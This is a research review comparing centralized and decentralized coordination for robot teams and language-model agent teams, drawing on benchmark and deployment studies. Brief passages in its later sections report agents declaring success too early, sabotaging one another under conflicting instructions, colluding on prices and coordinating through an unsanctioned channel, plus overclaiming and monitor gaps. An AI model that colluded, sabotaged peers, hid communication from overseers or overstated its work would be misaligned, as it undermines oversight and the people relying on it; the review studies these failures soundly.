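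*Decentralized Master-Mind* (2026) has the strongest results. Its best version solved every warehouse problem with 192 agents and 92.2% of the city problems with 256. The best earlier learned solver, from *Learning to Communicate Locally for Large-Scale Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (2026), solved 93.8% of the warehouse problems and 80.5% of the city problems. Learned policies therefore can't improve their success rate any further on the warehouse problems at this team size.

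Agents under distributed control still take longer routes than centrally planned ones. On mazes, the solver that communicates locally had a median cost 30% higher and a mean cost 40% higher than LaCAM*, a variant of LaCAM. The gap to the best central plans may be larger. In *Goal-Branching LaCAM* (2026), a slower central planner found plans with 19% lower cost than those of LaCAM*, though on different maps. *Decentralized Master-Mind* also reports costs relative to LaCAM*, but only for problems that the learned policy solved, which leaves out those where it did worst.

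Central planners also have limits, mainly in extreme bottlenecks. In *Local Guidance for Configuration-Based Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (2025), planners based on LaCAM solved every problem with 200 to 1,000 agents within 30 seconds. But on one dense maze in *Goal-Branching LaCAM*, LaCAM* solved only 80 of 125 problems. A new version that sends some agents to temporary goals solved 121.

### When local control is enough

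For distributed control to match central control on safety, robots must detect each other early enough to stop. Two robots that approach at 2 m/s each and brake at 1 m/s² each need 2 meters to stop, so they must detect each other at least 4 meters before they reach the minimum distance. A reaction delay of a quarter of a second adds another meter, and doubling their speed quadruples the braking distance. GCBF+ assumes a sufficient sensing radius, and the Def-MARL framework ignores communication delays and sensor noise.

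Robots must also be able to rely on each other's behavior. If robots A and B split a speed limit between them, A's half is safe only if B keeps to its own. The drones with distributed planners had no such agreement and had to predict each other's behavior, which may be why they broke the rules so often. A central filter removes the need for these predictions, as long as the group is small enough for it to handle.

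If robots meet these conditions and have enough space, a coordinator adds little to their safety. It helps more in corridors and doorways, where one robot has to back up or wait so that others can pass. The coordinator doesn't have to control every movement to do this. Zhang and colleagues, for example, are looking into a high-level planner that would resolve deadlocks while the robots avoid collisions themselves using GCBF+.

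## Controlled comparisons of language-model agent teams

Language-model agents complete about as many tasks when they debate as equals as when an orchestrator directs them. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025), the largest controlled comparison, found gaps of at most five percentage points between the two arrangements on five benchmarks. Central coordination matters more when agents can interfere with each other's work. Agents that divided up a coding project among themselves overwrote each other's files and failed far more tests than agents with assigned tasks.

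### Five team architectures

A language-model agent works in a loop. It reads the task, chooses a step such as a web search or a file edit, reads the result and continues. Agents in a team also exchange text messages. Kim and colleagues compare five architectures:

| Architecture | Who communicates | How the team reaches its result |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | Nobody | One agent does everything |
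| Independent | Nobody | A final step joins the agents' answers without comparing them |
| Decentralized | Every agent with every other agent | The agents debate for several rounds and settle on an answer |
| Centralized | Each worker with the orchestrator | The orchestrator assigns subtasks, then checks and merges the results |
| Hybrid | Workers with the orchestrator and, to a limited extent, with each other | The orchestrator merges the results |

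The single agent is equivalent to a joint controller because it sees everything and takes every action. In the decentralized team, each of the three agents receives messages from both of the others, so a communication radius of 1 covers the whole group. Comparing this team with a centralized one therefore measures the effect of removing the orchestrator, but not the effect of restricting which agents can communicate.

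The agents in these teams normally coordinate only at run time, through instructions and messages. They are usually copies of a finished model that was trained without teammates. They have no counterpart to a centralized critic, so results about centralized training with decentralized execution (CTDE) don't transfer directly. *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?* (2026) is an exception because it applies reinforcement learning to whole workflows, including one where an orchestrator plans, three workers propose solutions and another agent writes the final answer.

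### Centralized and decentralized teams on the same tasks

Kim and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with the same prompts and tools in every architecture. They ran all 45 combinations of model and architecture on four benchmarks, but only 40 on the other two because Anthropic had withdrawn one of the models. This gave 260 configurations in total. The figures here come from the 2026 revision of the study and may differ from those in the original version of December 2025.

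The table shows the share of tasks solved, averaged over the models.

| Benchmark | Type of task | Single agent | Centralized | Decentralized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Financial analysis | 0.349 | 0.631 | 0.609 |
| Workbench | Office work | 0.629 | 0.621 | 0.664 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Web research | 0.318 | 0.319 | 0.347 |
| PlanCraft | Making items in Minecraft | 0.568 | 0.282 | 0.332 |
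| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software bugs | 0.522 | 0.506 | 0.494 |

On the sixth benchmark, Terminal-Bench, which consists of command-line tasks, centralized teams scored 0.278 and single agents 0.344.

Decentralized teams did better than centralized ones on three of the five benchmarks in the table, and their average lead is 1.7 percentage points. Most of the differences could be due to chance. Even if every run is treated as independent, the margin of error is about 4 points on the benchmarks with 100 tasks, 6 points on Finance Agent and 11 points on SWE-bench Verified, where each configuration attempted only 20 tasks. Only the PlanCraft gap is larger than its margin, and that gap is doubtful because the paper later gives the decentralized score as 0.282, the same as the centralized one.

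Newer models also showed no consistent advantage for centralized or decentralized teams. On BrowseComp-Plus, GPT-5.2 scored 48% in both. Gemini 3.0 Pro scored higher in decentralized teams (50% against 44%), while Gemini 3.0 Flash scored higher in centralized ones (48% against 40%).

The architectures were only loosely matched for compute, although the paper describes them as matched. A single agent could take at most 10 steps, whereas three debating agents could take 27 in total and three workers under an orchestrator could take 45. On average, single agents used 7.2 turns, decentralized teams 26.1 and centralized teams 27.7. Single agents also solved about three times as many tasks per token (the unit of text a model processes), which wouldn't be possible if all systems had used the same number of tokens. The comparison between the two kinds of team is fairer, because they used similar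 numbers of turns.

These benchmarks mostly measure differences in performance. The agents don't have to stay within a shared budget or keep a minimum distance, so the benchmarks don't test whether an orchestrator would prevent violations of such constraints.

### When a team beats a single agent

The type of task matters much more than the choice between an orchestrator and debate. Financial analysis splits easily into parts. In one example, a worker reads regulatory news, another searches company filings and a third assesses the effect on operations. The orchestrator then combines their findings. A single agent has to do this one search at a time and covers less material.

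Making an item in Minecraft takes a short chain of steps that is hard to divide among agents. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the diorite into place and crafts the wall. In the centralized team, one agent researched the recipe, another checked an inventory that all the agents could already see, and a third did the crafting. The extra messages used up capacity that the agents needed for planning.

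*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) also found a benefit from dividing up a task. It planted defects in collections of files and asked agents to review them, testing six models in five scenarios with 20 runs for each combination. The lead agent reported 69.6% of the defects when its instructions required it to delegate work to subagents, compared with 49.9% when it had to work alone. Agents read more material with delegation, but reports on incomplete reviews could still be misleading. The experiment had no team without a lead agent, so it doesn't show whether the improvement required central coordination.

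Kim and colleagues conclude that adding agents stops helping once a single agent solves about 45% of the tasks. On SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, 94% of the combinations of model and benchmark fit this rule. However, their regression supports it less firmly than they suggest. The p-value for the effect rises from 0.004 in the simple analysis to 0.105 after an adjustment for similarities between results on the same benchmark. After that adjustment, the regression shows only that tasks easy for one agent are also easy for teams. Workbench doesn't fit the rule, because single agents solved 62.9% of its tasks and decentralized teams still did 3.5 points better.

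The same regression is meant to help engineers choose an architecture. It correctly predicted the best one for 87% of held-out configurations. For the three newer models, it predicted that hybrid teams would do best, but they didn't do best with any of the three.

### What the error amplification figures mean

The most quoted result from this study is that teams amplify errors by very different amounts:

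| Architecture | Error amplification |
|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 |
| Centralized | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 5.1 |
| Decentralized | 7.8 |
| Independent | 17.2 |

Kim and colleagues estimated the figures from the text of the agents' transcripts, as a measure of the extra work that coordination failures cause. The figures can't mean that independent teams failed 17 times as often as single agents, because single agents already failed more than half of the tasks. Even as a measure of extra work, they are hard to reconcile with another of the paper's results, in which Kim and colleagues found no coordination failures in independent teams.

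A more direct measure is the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's. Kim and colleagues report values of about 1.1 to 1.3. The paper's average success rates give 1.18 for independent teams, 1.01 for centralized teams and 0.98 for decentralized teams. By this measure, a lack of communication does some harm, but replacing an orchestrator with debate does not.

Error amplification also has no significant effect on performance once the regression accounts for other measures, such as the number of turns and messages (p = 0.66). Its interaction with the single agent's score has a p-value of 0.022, which isn't significant after correction for the number of effects tested. The regression is weak evidence about any of these measures, however, because Kim and colleagues gave each architecture one fixed value per measure and used it on all benchmarks. Five architectures aren't enough to separate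 the effects of messages, turns, redundancy, efficiency and error amplification.

The breakdown by type of error is more useful for judging what an orchestrator adds.

| Type of error | Baseline | Decentralized | Centralized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictory statements | 12.3–18.7% | 11.5% | 9.1% |
| Missing earlier information | 15.8–25.2% | 11.2% | 8.3% |
| Accumulated numerical errors | 20.9–24.1% | 18.3% | 18.3% |
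| Coordination failures | None | 3.2% | 1.8% |

Both arrangements catch errors, and the orchestrator catches slightly more. In a task with a shared budget, an orchestrator might therefore be slightly more likely to notice two agents planning to spend the same money, but it would be no better at noticing errors in their arithmetic.

### When agents divide the work themselves

Coding teams also have a coupled constraint, because two agents that edit the same file at the same time can destroy each other's work. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) compared teams whose tasks were assigned in advance with teams that divided up the tasks themselves. Each team had one to five agents, all running the same model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2). The teams wrote a mathematics library, analyzed data or drew an image in code.

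Every project had 20 subtasks. In the most parallel version, 18 of them were independent of each other, while in the most serial version, 16 depended on one another. This limits how much a team can save. According to Amdahl's law, if a fraction $p$ of the work can run in parallel, $s$ agents can speed it up by at most

$$\frac{1}{(1-p)+p/s}.$$

For five agents, the limit is 3.6 when 90% of the work can run in parallel and 1.2 when only 20% can.

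| Median over all runs | Assigned tasks | Agents divide the work |
|---|---|---|
| Speed relative to one agent | 1.36 | 0.88 |
| Failed tests | 4 | 19 |
| Seconds by which the slowest agent trailed the average | 2.64 | 1.42 |

Teams that divided the work themselves were typically slower than a single agent. They sent more messages and had more rounds in which agents talked without finishing anything. Adding agents raised their token use but didn't make them faster.

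Mieczkowski and colleagues observed three kinds of conflict in these teams:

- Two or more agents wrote to the same file at once, and one silently erased the other's changes.
- An agent replaced a file that a teammate had written in an earlier round.
- An agent started a subtask before a teammate had finished the work it depended on.

None of these conflicts occurred when the tasks were assigned in advance. This is the clearest evidence of a safety gap in language-model teams, although the failed tests come from intermediate stages and don't show how good the finished code was.

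The central component here was a fixed plan, drawn up with full knowledge of which subtasks depended on which, rather than an orchestrator that supervised the agents. The plan resembles the fixed shares that a planner could give the buildings in the power district if it knew their demands in advance. In real projects, dependencies often become clear only as the work proceeds, and a fixed plan would then work less well.

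Fixed assignments also made teams more vulnerable to slow agents, since no other agent could take over a delayed agent's subtask. In this experiment, the delays were much less harmful than the conflicts.

Some of the conflicts can be prevented without a coordinator. A file lock, which lets only one agent write to a file at a time, would prevent simultaneous edits no matter who assigned the tasks. The agents would still need a way to find out which subtasks were finished and which files to leave alone.

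### Designs between the two extremes

A team can also centralize some decisions and leave others to the agents. In *Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination*, Peng, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested 15 settings between full central coordination and none. Every setting used the same model, Qwen3-Next-80B, and the same five agents.

At one extreme, a central controller receives the whole task, plans the work, selects agents and reviews their results. At the other, the task goes to a network of agents, and whichever agent holds it can solve it, split it or pass it on. In the 13 intermediate settings, a coordinator breaks the task into pieces, sends each piece to the central controller or the network with a probability that depends on the setting, and combines the results.

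An intermediate setting had the highest average accuracy in five of six tests. This is limited evidence for mixed designs, because there were 13 intermediate settings and only two extremes, so an intermediate setting was more likely to rank first by chance. Peng and colleagues don't attribute the result to mixing either. On one test the best setting sent every piece to the network, and on another it sent almost every piece to the central controller.

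Their results allow a cleaner comparison. The last two columns of the table show settings where the coordinator split the task into the smallest pieces and sent all or almost all of them to the same place.

| Test | Whole task, central | Whole task, network | Pieces, central | Pieces, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH (reasoning puzzles) | 0.217 | 0.953 | 0.750 | 0.883 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 0.619 | 0.481 | 0.600 | 0.581 |
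| MMLU-Pro (exam questions), experience from BBH | 0.662 | 0.841 | 0.824 | 0.856 |
| MMLU-Pro, experience from MMLU-Pro | 0.705 | 0.643 | 0.839 | 0.839 |
| RBench-T (graduate-level questions) | 0.558 | 0.554 | 0.633 | 0.698 |
| SMFR (reasoning) | 0.243 | 0.042 | 0.411 | 0.344 |
| Average | 0.501 | 0.586 | 0.676 | 0.700 |

When given whole tasks, the central controller and the network differed by up to 74 points, and neither was consistently better. When a coordinator split the task first, they differed by at most 13 points and by 2.4 on average. Splitting the task also raised the central controller's average score by 18 points. Some of this may be specific to the software. The controller seems to have handled whole tasks badly, since it scored 0.217 on BBH while the network scored 0.953 with the same model.

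The network in the last column isn't fully decentralized, because a coordinator still splits the task and combines the results. If these results hold more widely, teams may need central coordination at the start and end of a task but not while the agents work on its pieces. But all six tests consist of questions with a correct answer, and the agents can't interfere with each other as they can in a shared code base.

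### Constraints that agents must satisfy together

Grötschla, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *AgentsNet*, tested explicit coupled constraints. Each agent can exchange messages only with its neighbors in a network and has to give its answer after a fixed number of rounds. The benchmark has five tasks:

- **Coloring:** every agent picks a color that none of its neighbors has picked.
- **Matching:** agents form pairs until no two unpaired neighbors are left.
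- **Vertex cover:** the group selects some agents so that every link has a selected agent on at least one end, with no selected agent to spare.
- **Leader election:** exactly one agent declares itself the leader.
- **Consensus:** all agents give the same answer, 0 or 1.

A run counts as solved only if the whole network satisfies the rule. The table shows the share of runs solved in networks of 4, 8 and 16 agents.

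| Model | Coloring | Matching | Vertex cover | Leader election | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62% | 75% | 73% | 89% | 99% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 58% | 55% | 40% | 96% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39% | 55% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 27% | 92% | 92% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 20% | 20% | 7% | 56% | 85% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5% | 12% | 22% | 86% | 99% |

These models date from 2025, and current ones would probably do much better. The pattern across tasks is more likely to last. Agents are good at agreeing on one value and worse at making different choices that fit together.

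The experiment doesn't include a coordinator, but coloring would be easy for one. The agents may use one more color than the largest number of neighbors that any agent has. A simple program that sees the whole network can therefore color the agents one by one and always find a color that no neighbor has taken. It would never break the rule, whereas teams using Gemini 2.5 Pro broke it in 38% of runs. Part of this gap comes from comparing a reliable program with a language model, so the gap overstates the benefit of coordination.

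The agents could also follow the program's method without a coordinator, for example by choosing in alphabetical order. They would first have to agree on the order, and a network of 16 agents has only six rounds in total. According to the transcripts, some teams agreed on a strategy too late to carry it out. In other teams, agents followed a strategy without telling their neighbors. Agents also tended to believe what their neighbors told them, including wrong claims about the network, and sometimes helped neighbors resolve a conflict.

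Grötschla and colleagues ran Gemini 2.0 Flash in networks of 20 to 100 agents, and its success rate fell steadily to almost zero as the networks grew. Some of this decline is due to the strict scoring, which requires every link to be free of conflict. If each link had a 99% chance of being free of conflict, independently of the others, a network with 30 links would succeed 74% of the time and one with 200 links only 13% of the time.

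More rounds of communication may not be enough for large teams to coordinate. *Silo-Bench* (2026) allowed teams of 2 to 100 agents up to 100 rounds and found that the models it tested still mostly could not coordinate in teams of 50 or 100. It ran each configuration only once, so its results for individual team sizes are uncertain.

Since teams score highly on leader election, one possible compromise is for agents without a coordinator to elect one. The leader could collect a description of the network, work out a coloring and send each agent its color. AgentsNet tests leader election and coloring separately, so it doesn't show whether teams could do both in the time available.

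Researchers have begun to study language-model agents using distributed constraint optimization, a classical framework in which each agent controls some of the decisions and the group looks for the best combination. *Terrarium* (2025) uses this framework to study security, for example what happens when an attacker plants false messages.

### When the orchestrator is the weak point

An orchestrator helps only if it understands the constraint. *COOP²* (2026) gave teams tasks that require cooperation, with a leader directing the workers in some of them. The leader assigned each worker a different job in easy tasks, but in hard ones it recognized that the agents had to coordinate and couldn't work out how in that environment.

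A central coordinator needs accurate information about what the team has done. In *DynaHMRC* (2026), language models controlled teams of different robots. As the number of robots grew, the decentralized system maintained its performance, while COHERENT, a centralized one, got worse. In one run, the central planner misjudged the team's progress, and every robot stood idle although an object was still missing. The two systems differ in more than who makes the plans, so centralization may not explain the whole difference in performance.

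The best model in a team may be more useful as a worker than as the orchestrator. Kim and colleagues tried both arrangements on BrowseComp-Plus:

| Strong and weak model | Strong orchestrator, weak workers | Weak orchestrator, strong workers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano | 19% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 3.7 | 37% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash | 18% | 23% |

The differences are small but all in the same direction. However, web research depends heavily on what the workers find, while enforcing a shared limit might depend more on the orchestrator.

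### Better coordination or more information?

In *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) object that most of this research compares systems that differ in both their architecture and the information they have. They credit the objection to Ruicheng Ao, Siyang Gao and David Simchi-Levi, who proved that such a comparison can't separate the two effects. Suppose a team with an orchestrator makes 30 web searches and a single agent makes 10. If the team does better, the orchestrator may have coordinated well, or the team may have read more.

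The objection applies to several of the experiments above. In the coding study, agents with assigned tasks benefited from a plan based on all the dependencies, whereas the other teams had to work out who should do what. Kim and colleagues' teams had the same tools as single agents but took far more turns. *Do More Agents Help?* (2026) acknowledges a similar problem with a workflow that started 6.25 subagents on average: no experiment held the number of agents fixed.

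An engineer choosing between two complete systems cares about the total effect of the coordinator, whatever its cause. In the power district, collecting information from every building is most of what a coordinator does, so removing that advantage would make the comparison pointless. But the cause matters to anyone who wants to know whether communication among the agents could replace the coordinator. If the benefit comes from the coordinator's information, sharing that information among the agents may be enough.

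Nechepurenko and Shuvalov ran their own test, giving every architecture the same model, Claude Opus 4.6, and the same tools and information. The agents estimated the probability of each of 100 events from a prediction market, without web search. The error in the table is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't).

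| Architecture | Error (lower is better) | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| Pipeline of three agents | 0.153 | $0.36 |
| Independent agents, averaged | 0.159 | $0.10 |
| Orchestrator with specialists | 0.162 | $0.31 |
| Debate | 0.170 | $0.23 |
| Discussion until agreement | 0.181 | $0.10 |

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov controlled for access to information but let the amount of computation vary, because they regard it as part of the architecture. No difference between any two architectures was statistically significant in a t-test, and no team beat the market's forecast, which had an error of 0.152.

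Independent agents did almost as well as the best architecture at less than a third of its cost. They had done worst in the study by Kim and colleagues, where the final step only joined their answers. Averaging their answers is also a form of central coordination, but it adds very little cost and requires no messages between agents.

Communication sometimes made forecasts worse. One question was whether the price of oil would reach a certain level in April, which it did. The independent agents gave this a probability of 58% and the orchestrator's team 55%, but the debating agents persuaded each other to lower theirs to 12%, and the agents that had to agree settled on 15%.

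Nechepurenko and Shuvalov estimate that a larger experiment would need about 500 questions to show whether discussion until agreement is really worse than the other architectures, and between 1,100 and 2,500 for most of the remaining comparisons. The difference between independent agents and an orchestrator was so small that detecting it would take more than a million questions.

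## What deployed agent teams show

Developers who run large teams of language-model agents have mostly settled on partial coordination. A planning agent or a person divides the work, while a shared repository, locks and automatic tests keep agents from damaging each other's results. The evidence comes mainly from the developers' own accounts. In the large coding and proof projects, no developer compared teams with and without a coordinator using the same model and budget. Their accounts therefore show which designs failed and what replaced them, but not how much each change helped.

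### From equal agents to planners and workers

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, used teams of agents to build a web browser from scratch as a research project. Lin explained in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (January 2026) that the first teams had no hierarchy. Each agent read a shared file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated its status. A file lock prevented simultaneous edits, but agents held it for too long, did not release it, or failed while holding it. Twenty agents got about as much done as two or three.

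If waiting for the lock was the only problem, these figures show how much of each task an agent spent holding it. Suppose a task takes an agent 60 minutes, and the agent holds the lock for 20 of them. The team can then finish only three tasks an hour, three times what one agent could do alone, however many agents there are. If a team works only two or three times as fast as one agent, each agent must hold the lock for between a third and half of the time a task takes.

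Lin then removed the lock and rejected an agent's edit only if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This was more reliable, but the agents still avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. A later account, by Lin, in *Towards self-driving codebases*, describes the designs that followed:

| Design | What went wrong | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Equal agents with a shared file | Agents waited for locks and avoided hard tasks | Agents got separate roles |
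| Planner, executor, workers and judge | The slowest worker held up each round, and the plan couldn't adapt | The executor also took over planning |
| One executor that plans and supervises | It stopped agents, did their work itself and declared success too early | Several planners shared the planning |
| Planners and workers with an integrator | All work had to pass through one agent | Workers merged their own changes |

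In the final design, a root planner is responsible for the whole project but writes no code. It can hand parts of the project to subplanners, which can divide them further. Workers don't communicate with each other. Each completes a task on its own copy of the code and reports to the planner that requested the task. The team therefore has central coordination when it divides the work but not when it merges the results. At its peak, the team made about 1,000 commits (saved changes to the code) an hour.

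The sequence has no matched control, because Lin switched from Claude Opus 4.5 to OpenAI models partway through and kept rewriting the prompts, which he considers more important than the model or the software around it.

Lin also relaxed the rule that every commit had to be free of errors. Under that rule, a single typo could stop the whole team, because many agents tried to fix it at once and got in each other's way. When he allowed some errors, their number stayed small and stable. He suggests having an agent clean up a separate copy of the code before each release. Allowing errors replaces a hard constraint with one that tolerates brief violations. This works for code because a later commit can repair an earlier one, but it would not work for collisions between robots.

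### Locks and tests instead of an orchestrator

A team at Anthropic got much further without a planner. Carlini, in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, describes how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into processor instructions. In two weeks and for just under $20,000, they produced 100,000 lines of code that could compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system.

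The agents had no orchestrator and could not message each other. An agent claimed a task by adding a file named after the task to a shared repository. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control software Git forced the second to choose another. After finishing, the agent merged the others' changes into its own copy, uploaded the result and removed the file. Merge conflicts were frequent, but the agents could resolve them.

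Cursor's agents all had to wait for one lock, whereas Carlini's had a separate lock for each task. This may explain why locks worked so much better in his project. But the teams also used different models and had different goals, so comparing the two projects doesn't isolate the effect of the locks.

Carlini's team had two main coordination problems. Late in the project, new features often broke existing ones. Carlini added automatic tests for every new commit, although he still lists such breakage among the project's limitations. The other problem came when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel. They all hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes, so 16 agents were no more useful than one.

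Carlini solved this with GCC, an established compiler that could already compile the kernel. A test program compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with the agents' compiler. If the resulting kernel failed, the agents could narrow down which of the selected files caused the problem. Agents working on different files then found different bugs, so they didn't need a planner to give each of them something different to do.

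Some pairs of files worked separately but failed together. As with a coupled constraint, checking one file at a time could not reveal these failures, so the agents needed an additional search to find the pairs.

Locks, tests and a shared repository also meet the definition of a central coordinator, since they receive every agent's work and check or combine it. So Carlini's agent team was not fully decentralized, even though it had no orchestrator. A developer who goes by kiankyars (2026) coordinated agents in the same way on a small imitation of the database SQLite, also without a matched control.

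### One proof, two ways of coordinating

Mathematical proofs suit large teams because software can check each part. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which dozens of agents wrote in Lean, a programming language for proofs. In the first attempts, agents lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively. The project succeeded after it switched to Prove2Me, a platform built around a graph that links each statement to the smaller statements it depends on.

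Agents use the graph to see which statements they can prove next. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University laboratory whose members helped build the platform, calls this shared structure the platform's key idea. Every statement and every proof has its own file, so agents can work in parallel without editing the same file. According to Anthropic's technical report, the agents also checked each other's statements. These checks matter because Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement was the right one to prove.

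*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a second run without Prove2Me or a researcher to direct the work. One lead agent assigned tasks to 999 helpers, which used a shared database to claim tasks, exchange notes and record finished work. A grader checked the proofs they submitted to the shared repository.

| | First proof | Second proof |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Dozens | 1,000 |
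| Coordination | Statement graph and occasional human direction | Lead agent, shared database and repository |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Output tokens | About 6 billion | About 2 billion |
| Length | 13 million lines | One-seventh as long |

The second run was easier. The agents used a newer model and started with a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 proved lemmas from the first run, so much of the planning was already done. There was no matched run without a lead agent, so it is impossible to tell how much the lead contributed.

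Hardware caused the clearest failure. When Martin and colleagues ran about 100 agents on one machine, they had to stop or restart more than half of the runs because memory, disk space or processing power ran out. Giving each agent its own virtual machine solved the shortages, but all 1,000 agents still depended on a common database.

The team also had a central safety filter, a classifier that checked every command and file edit before execution. If such a filter checks each action separately, it can miss violations of coupled constraints. A second monitor reviewed the whole team's actions, but only afterwards.

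### Leaders, communication and similar agents

Appointing a leader doesn't always improve coordination. In one experiment from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), teams of 10 to 80 agents spent 12 hours building a fantasy game. Some teams had instructions to organize themselves, some had prescribed roles, and others had a "CEO" agent that assigned the work. The instructions made little difference, and all the games were bad.

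The choice of model mattered more. In the 80-agent teams, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents proposed 876 and 980 sets of changes but merged few of them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of theirs, mainly because they rarely worked on each other's files. Only Sonnet 5 agents had both a high merge rate and a lot of shared code. A newer model may therefore not need the coordinator that an older one needs to prevent conflicts.

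Anthropic also let 45 agents search for software vulnerabilities while sharing a forum and reviewing each other's findings. A separate arbiter agent made the final decisions. Running Mythos Preview, the team found 266 vulnerabilities using 27 million tokens, whereas agents that worked separately found 21 using 6.5 million. Only 12 vulnerabilities appeared in both sets of results. The separate agents could search only certain parts of the code, so they are not a matched control. In those parts, the two methods found about the same number of vulnerabilities per token, so most of the team's apparent advantage may come from being free to search elsewhere.

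Agents had more trouble sharing a system with limited capacity. When they had to submit jobs to it and could not coordinate in any other way, they flooded it with automatic requests. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs. Anthropic reports no matched run with a coordinator, but suggests that a forum where agents agree on rules could help, depending on their instructions and willingness to cooperate. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) reports controlled tests in which a designated leader and clearly stated priorities improved results when agents shared a budget.

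Agents that run the same model tend to make the same choices, which makes overload more likely. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents chose the same name for their code branch. Agents that share a queue fail when they all choose the same moment, unlike the loading robots, which failed when they chose different bays. Giving each agent a different random delay could spread out the requests without a coordinator, but it would not help the agents detect when total demand was too high.

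Contradictory instructions are harder to resolve. Anthropic told three agents to convert the same program, each into a different programming language, without telling them about each other. Agents sabotaged one another's work in tests of every model. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its 120 runs, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or remained unsettled. A person or program with access to all three instructions could have spotted the contradiction before the agents started.

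### Which failures come from coordination

Researchers have also classified what goes wrong in agent teams. The best-known system is the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which Nechepurenko and Shuvalov credit to Cemri and colleagues (2025). Six expert annotators examined seven popular multi-agent frameworks on more than 200 tasks and refined their categories as they went. They identified 14 failure modes in three groups:

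| Group | Failure modes |
|---|---|
| System design | Disobeying the task instructions; disobeying the assigned role; repeating steps; losing the conversation history; not knowing when to stop |
| Misalignment between agents | Restarting the conversation; not asking for clarification; drifting off task; withholding information; ignoring another agent's input; acting against one's own reasoning |
| Verification | Stopping too early; checking too little or not at all; accepting wrong results |

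*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) attributes 32.3% of failures to misalignment between agents. The paper presents this as a result from its own agents, but its figures appear to match those in a revised version of the MAST paper, so they may describe the systems studied there instead.

The figure also overstates what better coordination could prevent. Ignoring another agent's input makes up only 1.9% of failures. Drifting off task accounts for 7.4% and not asking for clarification for 6.8%, but an agent working alone can make both mistakes. These shares have no matched control, so they can't show how many of the failures a different architecture would have avoided.

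*Think Locally* compares failed and successful runs for newer models. With Gemini 3 Flash, agents wrongly approved a result in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful runs. With Kimi K2, they did so in 83% of failed runs and 43% of successful runs. Part of this difference follows from the definition, since a run that ends with a wrong answer usually includes a failure to notice it.

Failure labels can also depend on which model assigns them. *MAESTRO* (2026) had several language models judge why agent teams had failed, and their labels sometimes differed even when the models had the same information and definitions. Small differences in how often each category appears therefore mean little when a language model assigned the labels.

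In the most extensive update, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) studied agents that work for different people or organizations. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* covers more than 2,500 runs with recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. Each agent had private documents and permissions, and could reach the others only by message. The researchers tagged events automatically, labeled behavior in several rounds, and checked important labels against records of what had happened. They identified 20 failure modes.

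Several of these failures would matter for a shared limit. Agents that delegated a task sometimes dropped or changed its constraints, such as a price ceiling or a required approval. In other runs, two agents filed records that contradicted each other. The successful agents compared their records line by line before filing them. Shekkizhar and colleagues did not run the same tasks with a central controller that could see all the private information, so the size of the safety gap between the two setups is unknown.

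### How communication spreads mistakes and violations

Agents rarely check what other agents tell them. Shekkizhar and colleagues found no case of an agent going back to a source to check a peer's factual claim. One agent wrongly reported that it had no web access, and the others accepted this and stopped trying. In a forecasting pipeline that Nechepurenko and Shuvalov tested, later agents gave a confident probability without checking whether earlier ones had found any real evidence. Both agent teams would have done better if their software had required a check before passing a claim on.

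Communication can also fail to spread information that the group needs. In another Anthropic experiment, groups of four agents chose between two options. The facts they all knew favored the wrong option, while facts known only to individual agents favored the right one. After discussion, groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85% of 400 episodes, compared with 17% to 36% for the other models. This test included a central comparison, in which a single agent with all the facts was right almost every time.

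Agents sometimes use good communication to break a rule together. Anthropic had three to eight agents compete as sellers, and those with a private channel had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed all direct channels, the agents still matched each other's prices through a public list. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had coordinated through an unsanctioned channel. Removing official channels therefore doesn't guarantee that agents act independently.

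### What a coordinator costs

The most common drawback of a central coordinator is delay. Lin's integrator was meant to control quality and resolve conflicts, but hundreds of workers had to wait for it. At the later peak of 1,000 commits an hour, a single integrator would have had 3.6 seconds for each commit. Several integrators could have shared the load, but they would have needed a way to detect conflicts between the changes they approved.

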